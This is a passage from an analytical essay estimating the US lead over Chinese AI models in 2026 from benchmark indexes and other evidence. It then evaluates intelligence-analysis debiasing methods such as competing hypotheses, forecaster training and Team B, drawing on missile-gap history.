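A lag in months is the time between one country's model first reaching a given score and a rival's model matching it. Measuring it requires a score that covers many abilities. The research organisation Epoch AI combines the results of many benchmarks, or standard sets of test problems, into a single Capabilities Index, using a statistical method that comes from school examinations. The method estimates each model's ability and each test's difficulty together, so two models can share a scale without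 having taken all the same tests.

Kimi K2.6, an earlier Moonshot model, scored 151.6. The scores come from the table behind Epoch AI's comparison of open and closed models.

| Model | Country | Release | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | United States | 7 August 2025 | 150.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | United States | 18 November 2025 | 153.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | China | 20 April 2026 | 151.6 |

K2.6 passed GPT-5's score 8.4 months after GPT-5 came out. It had still not matched Gemini 3 Pro, which was five months old. To get one figure, assume that the American frontier rose in a straight line between the two American releases, which were 103 days apart:

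(151.6 − 150.0) ÷ (153.5 − 150.0) × 103 ≈ 47 days

If scores rose in a straight line, the Americans would have reached 151.6 around 23 September 2025, which makes the lag a little under seven months. Scores actually rise in jumps, when companies release models. A writer can therefore make the gap look smaller by counting from Gemini 3 Pro, or larger by counting from GPT-5, without getting a fact wrong.

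The scores are also uncertain. According to Epoch AI, the frontier has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so an error of one point changes the estimated lag by nearly a month. Epoch's 90 per cent range for K2.6 is about 148 to 159. The models probably share much of that uncertainty, because their ranges are lopsided in the same way, but differences of a month or two between estimates still mean little.

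By this method, R1 was about three months behind. Its score of 139.3 lay between those of OpenAI's o1-mini, from September 2024, and o1, from December. Sputnik did something no American satellite had done, whereas R1 was a type of model that OpenAI had introduced four months earlier. Epoch estimates that Chinese models lagged by an average of seven months from 2023 to the end of 2025, with a range of four to 14. Every model at the frontier in that period was American.

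K3's estimated lag behind the US frontier depends heavily on the index used. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, an analysis by the pseudonymous commentator scaling01 (2026), put the lag at 1.2 to 1.6 months on Artificial Analysis's index and 4.4 to 5.3 months on a preliminary calculation of Epoch's. The Artificial Analysis index gives 58 per cent of its weight to short coding problems and multi-step tasks carried out by AI agents, areas where K3 was strong. Another commentator, thezvi, noted in *On Kimi K3* that the preliminary Epoch score fell exactly on the existing trend line for Chinese models. Someone who had been following that line in June would therefore have had little reason for alarm in July.

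These lags are all backward-looking. A reader may care more about how long China will take to match today's best American model. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, and by extending the trend lines, scaling01 estimated that a Chinese model would match it around March 2027. That lag of 11 months would be about twice the backward-looking one, but it is a forecast.

### Public tests and private ones

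The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, tested DeepSeek's V4 Pro in April 2026. By DeepSeek's own figures, the model was about as good as American models released two months earlier. CAISI (2026) estimated that it was about eight months behind and level with GPT-5.

CAISI's method resembles Epoch's. If a model has ability θ and a task has difficulty δ, the probability that the model solves the task is

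p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI then converts ability to a scale on which 400 points mean ten times the odds of success. DeepSeek's model got 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 got 1,260, so the odds differ by a factor of about 14:

10^(460 ÷ 400) ≈ 14

On a task that DeepSeek's model solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 14 times in 15.

The choice of tests accounts for the disagreement between DeepSeek and CAISI.

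| Test | Published problems? | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond, science questions | Yes | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| SWE-Bench Verified, software repairs | Yes | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| ARC-AGI-2, abstract puzzles | No | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| PortBench, rewriting programs in another language | No | 78% | 60% | 44% |

A model's scores on published tests rise faster than its general ability when its developers deliberately tune it to those tests or when the problems end up in its training data. American companies can tune their models to tests too. Tuning may not explain the whole pattern, since the unpublished tests also require different skills. But DeepSeek chose which results to publish, while CAISI chose its tests before it saw the results.

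CAISI works for a government that wants America to lead, so its results deserve some caution. But it reproduced DeepSeek's own result on the science questions, and it reported that V4 Pro cost less to run than the closest American equivalent on five of seven tests. Chinese models aren't always far behind on unpublished tests. In Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026), K3 came second on a private test of office work, with 1,543 points to Fable 5's 1,574.

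### A gap of 2.7 per cent

The best-known figure for the gap in 2026 comes from Stanford University's AI Index, an annual survey of the field. Stanford found that the top American model led the top Chinese one by only 2.7 per cent in March, according to Caixin Global's *US and China reach near parity in AI model performance* (2026).

The 2.7 per cent figure comes from Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. ciw.news' *China closes the AI model gap but trails the U.S* gives ratings of 1,503 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 1,464 for China's Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview. The 39-point gap is 2.7 per cent of 1,464, but that percentage means almost nothing because the rating scale's zero point is arbitrary. If Arena added 1,000 points to every model's rating, the gap would shrink to 1.6 per cent without any change in the models.

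The difference in points does mean something. On the usual scale for such ratings, 39 points give the probability that a voter prefers the American model:

1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−39 ÷ 400)) ≈ 0.56

Voters preferred GPT-5 to the smaller GPT-5 mini by about the same margin, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Yet the two models are more than four points apart on Epoch's index, which is equivalent to nearly four months of progress. Voters can judge whether an answer reads well more easily than whether a long proof or program is correct, so Arena probably understates differences on hard problems.

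Stanford's own figures also cast doubt on a steadily closing gap. In February 2025 R1 was within 0.4 per cent of the top American model on the same measure, so the American lead was larger in March 2026 than 13 months earlier.

### Training on a rival's answers

One cheap way to catch up is to train a model on a stronger model's answers to many questions, a practice usually called distillation. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this with its Claude models. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, made the same accusation against Moonshot, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

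Epoch's essay estimates that distillation can cut the computing needed for broad abilities several-fold, though the evidence is patchy. Distillation works less well as the copy gets smaller. On a mathematics competition, R1 scored 79.8 per cent, a distilled model nearly as large scored 72.6, and a tiny one scored 28.9. The amount of text needed is not an obstacle, since about 4 billion tokens (words or parts of words) were enough to distil R1, and MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion from Claude.

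A model distilled from a rival's model does have the abilities it demonstrates on tests, but its scores are weaker evidence that its maker could get ahead, because nobody can overtake a model just by copying it. In the Freeman Spogli Institute's podcast interview *Anthropic, OpenAI, and the New Frontier of Artificial Intelligence in National Security*, Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security policy, put the American lead at six to nine months in the summer of 2026, and thought it might be closer to 18 without distillation. Sasha Baker, who has the same job at OpenAI, guessed about six months and added that Chinese researchers would have very capable models even without distillation. Both companies want the government to act against distillation, so the 18-month figure deserves more scepticism than the estimate of six to nine months, which fits the independent estimates.

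### Chips, money and users

The American lead in compute, the processing power that companies use to train and run models, is much larger than the lead in test scores. According to Epoch's essay, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu AI, two leading Chinese developers, combined. According to Epoch's database, the Chinese model Kimi K2 Thinking used about a sixteenth as much training compute as GPT-5, though the GPT-5 figure is speculative.

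A count based on legal sales to China would miss the restricted Nvidia chips that Chinese companies have obtained through smuggling networks, and the computing power they have reportedly rented in data centres in countries such as Malaysia. A count based on US export approvals would include chips that never arrived. The US government cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy Nvidia's H200 chips, but Nvidia had delivered none by mid-2026 because Beijing was steering its companies towards Chinese suppliers, according to The Cipher Brief (2026).

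American investors put $285.9 billion of private money into AI in 2025, about 23 times the $12.4 billion that Chinese investors put in. The Next Web (2026) compares these Stanford figures with the 2.7 per cent gap. The comparison makes American spending look more wasteful than it may be, because private investment excludes China's state-backed guidance funds and much of the American money went into data centres and companies whose results will come later. Investment is an input, like the number of Soviet engineers in the 1950s, and is easier to count than results.

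China leads on some measures of AI use. By March 2026 developers had made more than 100,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen models on the sharing site Hugging Face, the largest such family there, according to USCC. In the 30 days to early October, DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash was the most-used model on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models. It handled about 85 trillion tokens, according to China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026). These figures somewhat overstate China's position. Epoch points out that most people who use Claude don't go through OpenRouter, and cheap models attract work that uses many tokens and earns little.

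The United States makes the best AI models, but Americans have been slow to adopt AI. Stanford ranked the country 24th in the world, with 28 per cent of people using AI, compared with 61 per cent in Singapore.

### What outsiders cannot test

American analysts needed four years, a spy and a new type of satellite to learn how few missiles the Soviet Union had, while British and American testers published their results on Kimi K3 one week after its release. Published model weights are about as good an index, in Jervis's terms, as a rival could offer, because the company cannot take them back.

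The most powerful American models are harder to test because their makers hold them back. Anthropic's staff were using a version of Mythos Preview by 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it, according to scaling01. Comparisons of public models therefore cover only what American companies have chosen to sell and Chinese companies have chosen to publish. If the Americans hold back more, the real gap is larger than the tests show. Chinese companies have unreleased models too, and Carlos Perez of the security firm TrustedSec told The Cipher Brief that the true gap "may be smaller or larger than public comparisons suggest". He is right, but it would be a mistake to treat the unknown part as a Chinese advantage, just as the Air Force treated missiles it could not find as a Soviet one.

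Military use of AI is also hidden, and a lead in models is a poor guide to it. Armed forces take years to adopt new technology, so a rival six months behind in models could be ahead in using them. DeepSeek's software has been used in Chinese military health care, which is very different from commanding weapons. No published comparison of the two countries' military AI supports a claim that either is ahead.

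### Where the gap stands in late 2026

The best estimate is that the strongest American models on sale are about six months ahead of the best Chinese ones, with a reasonable range of four to nine months.

| Source | Period | What it compares | American lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 2023–2025 | Many benchmarks | 7 months on average |
| CAISI | April 2026 | Benchmarks in five fields, some unpublished | About 8 months |
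| Epoch AI | January–May 2026 | Open models against closed ones | 4 months on average |
| scaling01 | July 2026 | Kimi K3 on Epoch's index | 4.4–5.3 months |
| scaling01 | July 2026 | Kimi K3 on Artificial Analysis's index | 1.2–1.6 months |

Epoch's estimate of a four-month lag corresponds to an average gap of eight points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. OpenAI took eight and a half months to get from one to the other, so the same data can support a lag of four months or twice that, depending on how one matches the models.

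Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University told China Daily, a state newspaper, that the gap was two to three months. Only the Artificial Analysis index shows a gap that small. In late November, Ahmed (2026) warned in the Tom's Hardware article *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the gap could reach nine months because of export controls, immature Chinese chips and the American crackdown on distillation.

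The gap appears to have been closing. Britain's AI Security Institute put open models six to ten months behind at the start of 2025 and four to seven months behind in a later analysis. Bloomberg Intelligence, a financial research service, put the average performance gap at 10 to 15 per cent over the year to mid-2026, then at 9 per cent in May and 6 per cent in June (*China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%*, 2026). The gap fell to about 3 per cent after DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash in September.

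That last figure should be treated carefully, because a model can be close to the frontier on average and far behind it on long, demanding work. On Surge AI's *DAYJOB*, a private test of tax work, the same DeepSeek model passed 1.2 per cent of attempts, while the best American model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, passed 10.8 per cent. Surge designed the test itself, and OpenAI's best result was under 5 per cent, so this is not a clean comparison of the two countries.

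The gap in compute seems more likely to grow than shrink over the next two or three years. American companies are building data centres on a scale that Chinese companies cannot match under export controls. Tang Jie of Zhipu AI, who has good reason to promote Chinese models, has said the gap between the two countries "is actually widening". If compute matters as much as Epoch thinks, China's lag in models should eventually grow too, unless its own chips improve quickly.

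Measurements support several claims of a Chinese lead. China makes the best open-weight models and leads in AI publications and patents. Its models are often cheaper for similar work, and one of them, K3, was the best in the world at front-end coding when it came out. None of the broad indexes supports the claim that China has overtaken the United States in AI as a whole.

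## Methods for correcting overreading, and how well they work

Tests can compare today's AI models but not those of 2030, and for most of the missile gap period American analysts had no missiles to count. In such cases, estimates depend on how well people reason from incomplete evidence. Intelligence agencies have tried to improve that reasoning with a technique for weighing hypotheses, training in probability, rules for writing reports and formal challenges to the accepted view. These are forms of what psychologists call debiasing, procedures that aim to reduce predictable errors of judgment. The agencies adopted most of these methods before anyone had tested them, and the results since then have varied considerably.

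### Analysis of competing hypotheses

Richards Heuer, the CIA veteran who warned against mirror-imaging, devised Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH) to make analysts consider explanations other than their favourite. In the chapter of that name, he called it a "surprisingly effective, proven process". American and British agencies promoted it widely after the errors over Iraqi weapons.

The analyst lists every plausible hypothesis and all the relevant evidence, then draws a matrix with the hypotheses as columns and the evidence as rows. The analyst rates how well each item fits each hypothesis, from −2 for highly inconsistent to 2 for highly consistent, and removes items that fit every hypothesis equally well, because they don't help in choosing between them. The analyst then adds up only the negative ratings and treats the hypothesis with the fewest points against it as the most likely.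 Finally, the analyst checks how much the conclusion depends on a few items, reports on all the hypotheses and lists future events that would change the ranking.

Removing evidence that fits competing hypotheses about equally well is a good defence against overreading. A published plan to lead the world fits a country that is behind about as well as one that is ahead, so an analyst would leave it out of a matrix comparing the evidence with those two hypotheses.

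The scoring rule is much weaker. Suppose four items strongly support hypothesis A and a fifth strongly contradicts it, while hypothesis B has almost no support and one mild objection. A scores −2 and B scores −1, so the analyst must rank B first. The rule resembles the philosopher Karl Popper's principle that evidence can refute a general law but never prove it, as one black swan refutes "all swans are white". But "the Soviet Union is mass-producing missiles" is a claim about one country at one time, and a single awkward fact rarely refutes such a claim. The method also does not account for base rates, meaning how often something happens in similar cases.

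*The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019) tested the method, known as ACH, on 50 British intelligence analysts. A randomly chosen half learned and used ACH, while the others worked as they liked and were trained afterwards. Everyone read about a man from an imaginary region whose four tribes made up 5, 20, 30 and 45 per cent of the population. The analysts knew how common each of 12 traits was in each tribe, and which traits the man had. Bayes' rule, treating the traits as independent, gives a 46 per cent chance that he belonged to the most likely tribe and a 31 per cent chance that he belonged to the next.

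| | Used ACH | Did not use ACH |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the most likely tribe | 36% | 33% |
| Used the tribes' shares of the population | 12% | 52% |
| Considered how well each trait told the tribes apart | 80% | 32% |
| Reached a conclusion that matched their own working | 64% | 100% |

Five of the 25 trained analysts followed the rule to count only contrary evidence. Most added up the evidence on both sides, which is the better strategy.

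The analysts also gave each of the four tribes a probability. These should have added up to 100 per cent, but on average they came to 177 for the ACH group and 154 for the others. The ACH group's probabilities were slightly less accurate, though the difference could easily be due to chance. The technique helped analysts see which traits were informative, but those who saw this best were no more accurate than the rest of their group.

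A simple correction afterwards worked better than the training. If an analyst gives probabilities of 20, 30, 40 and 30 per cent, the total is 20 points too high, and subtracting 5 from each gives 15, 25, 35 and 25. Applied to all 50 analysts, this type of correction cut the average error by 35 per cent. Averaging the group's corrected answers brought the reduction to 61 per cent. Some of the gain is mechanical, because averaging brings even random numbers closer to the truth. But the averaged answers also ranked the tribes better, which averaged random numbers never did.

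Averaging forecasts cancels the errors that differ between forecasters but not the errors they share. In August 1960, rival American forecasts of how many launchers the Soviets would have in mid-1963 averaged 433, and the true number was 91.

The experiment was not entirely fair to ACH. The technique is mainly supposed to make analysts think of possibilities they would have missed, but the scenario already named all four tribes. Dhami and colleagues answer that a method that does not help with a tidy problem is unlikely to help with a messy one. That is plausible, but the experiment did not test it.

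Martha Whitesmith, then at King's College London, tested the version of analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) that the Cabinet Office taught to British intelligence staff, using a more realistic problem adapted from the intelligence on Iraqi weapons. ACH made no significant difference to how many people favoured evidence for what they already believed, or gave information too much weight because of when they read it. In an earlier American experiment with 24 people, ACH reduced the bias towards confirming evidence among novices but not among experienced analysts, who had shown less of it to begin with. Across six published experiments, some by Mandel and his colleagues, the technique as a whole brought little or no benefit.

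These studies were small, so they could have missed a modest benefit, but they give agencies no reason to make ACH compulsory. Listing alternative hypotheses takes little effort and may be worth keeping without the scoring. A British defence handbook has already replaced the original scale with the better question of how likely the evidence would be if the hypothesis were true.

### Training people to forecast

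The evidence for teaching probability is stronger, because researchers could compare forecasts with what happened. From 2011 to 2015 a research agency of the American intelligence community ran a tournament in which university teams forecast world events. The winner was the Good Judgment Project, whose leaders included the psychologists Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock. Volunteers answered questions that intelligence officials cared about, such as whether Russia would test an ICBM by a certain date.

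The organisers randomly assigned volunteers to training or no training. The course took less than an hour and taught people to begin with base rates, average independent estimates, revise forecasts in proportion to new evidence and watch for common biases. The Brier score measured accuracy as the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which was 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. If an event does not happen, a forecast of 80 per cent scores 0.64 and a forecast of 20 per cent scores 0.04.

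Trained forecasters did better than untrained ones in all four years, by 10, 12, 6 and 7 per cent. In the last year, trained forecasters could tick a box to show which lesson they had used. Forecasts that used base rates were more accurate than the rest, but those that used the part of the course on political actors and institutions were not. The forecasters chose their own methods, so this comparison between lessons is weaker evidence than the random trial.

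Mellers and colleagues reported in 2014 that training, working in teams and grouping the best forecasters together had "dramatically increased" accuracy in a forecasting tournament. They were describing their own winning methods, though the tournament's sponsor scored the forecasts. Later results are mixed. In a trial described in *Hybrid Forecasting of Geopolitical Events* (2024), people given half an hour of training forecast better than people who read popular articles about forecasting. The average trained person did better than about 70 per cent of the untrained group. But Karvetski, Huang and colleagues re-examined the original tournament in *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) and found no significant gain from training among 413 forecasters who were new to a season.

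They mainly studied the written reasons people gave for their forecasts. They had a language model rate about 55,000 of these for sixty patterns, such as using past cases, oversimplifying or showing extreme confidence. The ratings identified weak forecasters better than they identified the best ones. For a single forecast, the ratings correlated only weakly with accuracy (0.19, where 1 would be perfect). Human raters did worse on the same material and strongly favoured long explanations, although length had almost nothing to do with accuracy. The length of a 793-page report on China is therefore probably little evidence that its forecasts are accurate.

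The tournament questions stayed open for weeks or months, and the volunteers were mostly well-educated people who enjoyed forecasting. Nobody has shown that an hour's training improves forecasts about technology several years away. The practical answer is to break a distant question into near ones that can be scored sooner. For example, "Will a Chinese model top this index by June?" can be scored years before "Will China lead in AI in 2030?"

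### Rules for writing estimates

Since 2007 American intelligence agencies have had common standards for their reports, set out in Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203), which the Director of National Intelligence revised in 2015. Analysts must describe how good their sources are, separate information from assumptions, consider alternatives and explain any change from earlier judgments. They must also use probability words with fixed meanings, so that "likely" means 55 to 80 per cent, "very likely" 80 to 95, and "unlikely" 20 to 45. Confidence is separate because it concerns the quality of the evidence. An analyst can have low confidence in a judgment that something is very likely, but may not state the confidence level and the probability in the same sentence.

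These rules closely match the errors of the missile gap. The December 1957 estimate gave a date by which the Soviet Union "could" have 500 missiles, and "could" is not a term on the scale. Under ICD 203 the drafters would have had to say how likely the figure of 500 was. They would also have had to display more prominently their admission, in paragraph 31, that they had no evidence of such a plan.

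Readers do not always interpret the directive's probability terms as intended. In 2019 Bonnie Wintle and colleagues showed 924 people statements that used them. Without any guide, people's interpretations fell within the official range about a third of the time. Printing the numbers in brackets after the words, which agencies could start doing immediately, raised this to two thirds. A link to a table of definitions hardly helped.

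It is much harder to say whether the directive has made estimates more accurate. Reviewers can see at once whether a report mentions alternatives, but they may wait years to learn whether it was right, and a report can follow every formal rule and still be wrong. Scoring old forecasts against what happened is a better check. When researchers did this for a Canadian intelligence unit, they found that the analysts were too cautious, because events they called probable happened more often than their figures implied. A general warning against exaggeration would have made their forecasts less accurate.

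### Devil's advocates and real opponents

A devil's advocate's job is to argue against the prevailing view, whether or not they believe the argument. After the surprise attack on Israel in October 1973, Israeli military intelligence set up a small office to write papers disputing its own department's conclusions.

Assigning someone to play devil's advocate can reinforce the view being challenged. In experiments published in 2001, the psychologist Charlan Nemeth and her colleagues found that people thought more originally when they faced someone who truly disagreed than when they faced an assigned devil's advocate. The role-playing tended to make people think of further reasons for what they already believed.

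Hearing two opponents argue seems to help people judge claims more than hearing one advocate. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested this by having people judge disputed claims with the help of AI systems. Some heard two systems argue opposite sides, and others consulted a single system that argued for one answer. The debate improved people's Brier scores from 0.272 to 0.231, while the one-sided adviser worsened them from 0.266 to 0.335. Always answering 50 per cent scores 0.25, so people did only slightly better than that after the debate and considerably worse after consulting the single adviser.

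Even genuine dissent can fail, as the Army's and Navy's did over the missile gap. It works only if someone is required to answer it, for instance by stating what evidence would show the dissenters were wrong.

### Team B

The most famous outside challenge to American estimates made them less accurate. By the mid-1970s critics had noticed that the agencies had underestimated the Soviet missile build-up of the 1960s, and the president's board of intelligence advisers wanted outsiders to review the evidence. One CIA director refused, but his successor, George H. W. Bush, agreed in 1976. Three panels of outsiders, known as Team B, studied Soviet missile accuracy, air defences and strategic aims, while the CIA's own analysts, Team A, worked from the same secret material.

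Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian of Russia, led the panel on strategic aims, whose members included Paul Nitze. The panel accused the agencies of mirror-imaging, meaning that they counted weapons while assuming Soviet leaders thought about deterrence as Americans did. The agencies had done this in the 1960s. But the panel then assumed that Soviet leaders wanted to be able to fight and win a nuclear war, and interpreted the evidence to fit.

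The panel's estimates were too high. It thought the Soviet Union might build about 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, but the Soviets had only 235 by then. It also found no sign that the Soviet navy had a new way to detect American submarines without sound, yet suggested that the navy might have deployed one anyway. The Air Force had reasoned the same way in 1961 about missile launch sites that had not been found.

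According to *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't*, American intelligence had thought that half the warheads from the newest Soviet missiles would land within about 470 metres of the target. After Team B, a group of outsiders, challenged this estimate, the agencies generally assumed about 400 metres. Soviet records show that the real figure was 650 to 700 metres. The original estimate had already overstated the missiles' accuracy, and Team B's challenge made the error larger.

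The next Soviet missiles were better, but American estimates improved faster. The agencies put their accuracy at 220 to 280 metres, against 350 to 400 in Soviet planners' own figures. Small differences matter a great deal here. If half of all warheads land within a distance c of the target, the chance that one lands within a distance r is

1 − 0.5^((r ÷ c)²)

Suppose that a warhead destroys a silo if it lands within 280 metres, and that the attacker fires two warheads at each silo. With c at 250 metres, the middle of the American range, the chance of destroying a silo is about 82 per cent. With c at 375 metres, the middle of the Soviet range, it is about 54 per cent. An attack on America's 1,000 Minuteman silos would leave about 180 intact in the first case and 460 in the second.

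This calculation was behind the "window of vulnerability", a period in the early 1980s when the Soviet Union would supposedly be able to destroy nearly all American land-based missiles. In 1981 the agencies estimated that two warheads would already destroy a silo 75 to 80 per cent of the time. By 1991 the Soviet force had barely reached the capability they described. Even then, American submarines and bombers could have struck back.

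The records also contradict Team B's view of Soviet aims. Soviet planners decided around 1970 to build a force that could survive an attack and retaliate. They spent heavily on mobile launchers, early warning and protecting missiles against nuclear explosions, and dropped a guided warhead that would have made their missiles far more accurate. They planned for 6,200 to 6,500 ICBM warheads, while American analysts in 1981–82 predicted about 10,000 by 1988. Pavel Podvig, who studied the papers, thinks the momentum of the arms industry drove the build-up more than any plan for victory, though he doesn't call the build-up benign.

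Some of this counts against the agencies more than against Team B, because the figures come from later official estimates. But by then the agencies had adopted much of the panel's outlook. By 1978 they were writing that the Soviet goal was to "fight, survive, and win a nuclear war".

The design of the exercise explains much of the error. The organisers chose outsiders who already thought the estimates were too low, and nobody set up a third team to argue that they were too high. This was understandable after ten years of underestimates, but the pressure came from only one side, as it did for the people who consulted a single AI adviser. The panel on aims inferred intentions from doctrine and capabilities from intentions, so a missing weapon could not count against its theory. Nobody asked either team for numerical forecasts that a later reviewer could score.

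### When being wrong would be a disaster

A careful estimate can still be a poor guide to action if a mistake would be catastrophic. Hilsman wanted policymakers in 1961 to know the largest Soviet force the evidence allowed, and Alsop wanted missiles as insurance. Chorev and Predd (2025) make a similar case in *America Should Assume the Worst About AI*. They note that the September 2001 attacks, the Arab revolutions and Russia's invasion of Ukraine each upset a president's plans, although officials could have foreseen many of the forces behind them. They argue that AI could bring larger shocks, so officials should prepare now for the most difficult scenarios. Despite the title, they ask officials to prepare for the worst more than to believe it will happen, and they recommend "humility and caution" in choosing between AI strategies.

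There is a simple rule for this. A precaution is worth buying when the probability of the loss, multiplied by its size, exceeds the cost of the precaution. If the chance that a rival gains a dangerous lead is 0.1, the loss would be 100 and a precaution that prevents it costs 5, then

0.1 × 100 = 10, which is more than 5

The government should pay, and it can do so without claiming that the rival is ahead. It can even tell the public that a dangerous lead is unlikely. The rule also works when the probability is very uncertain, because officials need only decide whether it is above the break-even point, here 5 per cent (5 ÷ 100).

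People who assume the worst count the size of the loss twice, because they also use it to raise the probability. If a loss of 100 has a probability of 0.1, spending up to 10 to prevent it is justified. Someone who raises the probability to 1 because the loss would be so terrible will accept spending up to 100.

The sum leaves out that few precautions remove the whole risk and that some create new dangers. A precaution that removes only 40 per cent of the risk is worth 4 in this example, so it is not worth buying at 5. If building more weapons adds a 3 per cent chance of a war that would do 200 in damage, the expected damage is 6. Added to the price of 5, that makes 11, which is more than the 10 the weapons save. The political scientist Charles Glaser calls a build-up that fits a country's situation badly "suboptimal arming", a term the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists applies to past races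 for new weapons.

Very large losses cause the most trouble. If the loss is 10,000 instead of 100, a probability of one in a thousand is enough to justify the same spending, and almost any threat can pass the test. If a rival's AI might cause a catastrophe, a hurried programme to beat it might too, so a consistent calculation must include that loss in full.

The best precautions are therefore those that would be useful even if the threat never came, or that officials can cancel cheaply. Examples include better protection against the theft of AI models and regular testing of foreign models. McNamara's option to add Minuteman missiles later if the Soviet force grew was a similar hedge.

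### Checking a claim about China and 2030

Claims like "China's goal of leading the world in AI by 2030 shows that it is overtaking the United States" have caused a lot of trouble.

The goal in the 2017 plan is a target without a budget, so it is weak evidence of capability. Budgets and working models have followed, and analysts should cite these instead because they are better evidence.

Next come the other explanations. The useful question for each is what else one would expect to see if it were true.

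| Why China might have set the goal | What one would then expect | What has happened |
|---|---|---|
| It is overtaking the United States | Chinese models reach new scores first | Only in a few areas, such as front-end coding |
| It is behind and wants to catch up | Admissions of weakness and spending on weak points | Yes, especially on chips |
| Beijing wants to steer officials and investors | Local plans and funds, but no clear national budget | Yes |
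| Beijing mainly wants AI used throughout the economy | Targets for adoption and output | Yes, above all in the AI Plus plan |
| Beijing is answering foreign plans | References to other countries' strategies | Yes, in the opening pages |

Several of these can be true together, and all but the first fit the record well. The goal is about equally likely under each, so it does little to distinguish them.

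"Overtaking" should mean that China's best models will pass America's. Among models now on sale, the strongest American ones are about six months ahead. The gap appears to have narrowed, which gives the claim some support, but it may keep narrowing for a long time without China taking the lead.

The base rate comes from earlier plans. By a strict standard, China met its goals in about 40 per cent of the industries in Made in China 2025. Leading in AI looks harder than most of those, because it depends on advanced chips, where China missed its goals, and requires invention as well as catching up. But Chinese companies are already close, and the country has a large supply of engineers and money. Lowering the estimated chance of success from 40 to about 20 per cent for the chips and the need for invention seems reasonable, though this is a judgment and somebody else could defend 10 or 30.

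The probability has no clear meaning until the event is defined exactly. "World-leading level" could mean first place or a place among the leaders, which China arguably has now. Here it is the chance that, at the end of 2030, a Chinese company's model has the highest score on a broad index that includes unpublished problems.

It is also important to decide beforehand what would change the estimate. Suppose the test is whether a Chinese model holds first place on such an index for three months before the end of 2027. If China is on course to lead in 2030, the chance of that might be 50 per cent, and otherwise 10 per cent. If it happens, the estimate should rise from 20 per cent to

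(0.2 × 0.5) ÷ (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.1) ≈ 56 per cent

If it does not happen, the estimate should fall to about 12 per cent. Large-scale production of advanced Chinese chips should also raise the estimate, and a gap that stays above nine months for a year should lower it. Another speech or five-year plan should barely change it. Anyone who finds every outcome alarming has the same problem as the Air Force intelligence chief in 1961, who expected new suspect sites to replace any that proved false.

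Finally, groups in both countries benefit from the claim, including American companies seeking contracts and Chinese officials seeking prestige, while companies that want to sell chips to China benefit from a less alarming account. These interests are a reason to ask for evidence, but they don't prove a claim wrong. During the missile gap, for example, the Army and Navy had an interest in low estimates of Soviet missiles, and their estimates were closer to the truth than the Air Force's.

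The narrower claim that remains is that China intends to lead and has perhaps a one-in-five chance of having the best model at the end of 2030. Under the hedging rule, that chance is more than enough to justify sensible precautions.

### What outsiders can check

Most of that check needed nothing secret.

| Question | What public data allow | What needs government access |
|---|---|---|
| Is the plan real? | Comparing the text with published budgets and contracts | Internal orders and secret budgets |
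| How often do such plans succeed? | Almost everything | Secret programmes, which have no public targets |
| How good are the models? | Testing any model that is on sale or published | Unreleased Chinese models |
| How many chips does China have? | Company accounts, trade figures, photographs of data centres | Smuggling investigations and hidden sites |
| How good is its military AI? | Contracts, journals and parades | Performance in exercises |
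| What do its leaders want? | Speeches and patterns of spending | Private conversations |

Government testers in the United States also need American companies to cooperate, because a comparison that omits their unreleased models will understate the American lead. Secret information does not guarantee a better answer, as the missile estimates of June 1961 showed. A claim that depends on the right-hand column deserves a separate label so readers know they are taking it on trust.

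### The risk of complacency

Each of these methods can also lead analysts to miss a real danger. An analyst who applied a low base rate mechanically would have dismissed Japan's memory chips in 1976 and China's electric cars in 2015. A reader who hears "probably not" and stops watching also makes an error, because an event with a 20 per cent chance still happens one time in five.

Reassuring assessments go out of date as quickly as alarming ones. In 2022 the Bulletin mocked the "frothier warnings" about an AI gap with China, pointing to American strength in chips, research and talent, though it also warned against complacency. The American lead was real, but anyone still relying on that assessment when DeepSeek released R1 would have been badly surprised.

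If an agency punishes analysts only for false alarms, they will soon stop raising alarms. Scoring forecasts with the Brier score avoids this because it penalises false alarms and missed threats equally. A forecaster who gives a 10 per cent chance to something that happens scores 0.81, the same as one who gives a 90 per cent chance to something that does not.
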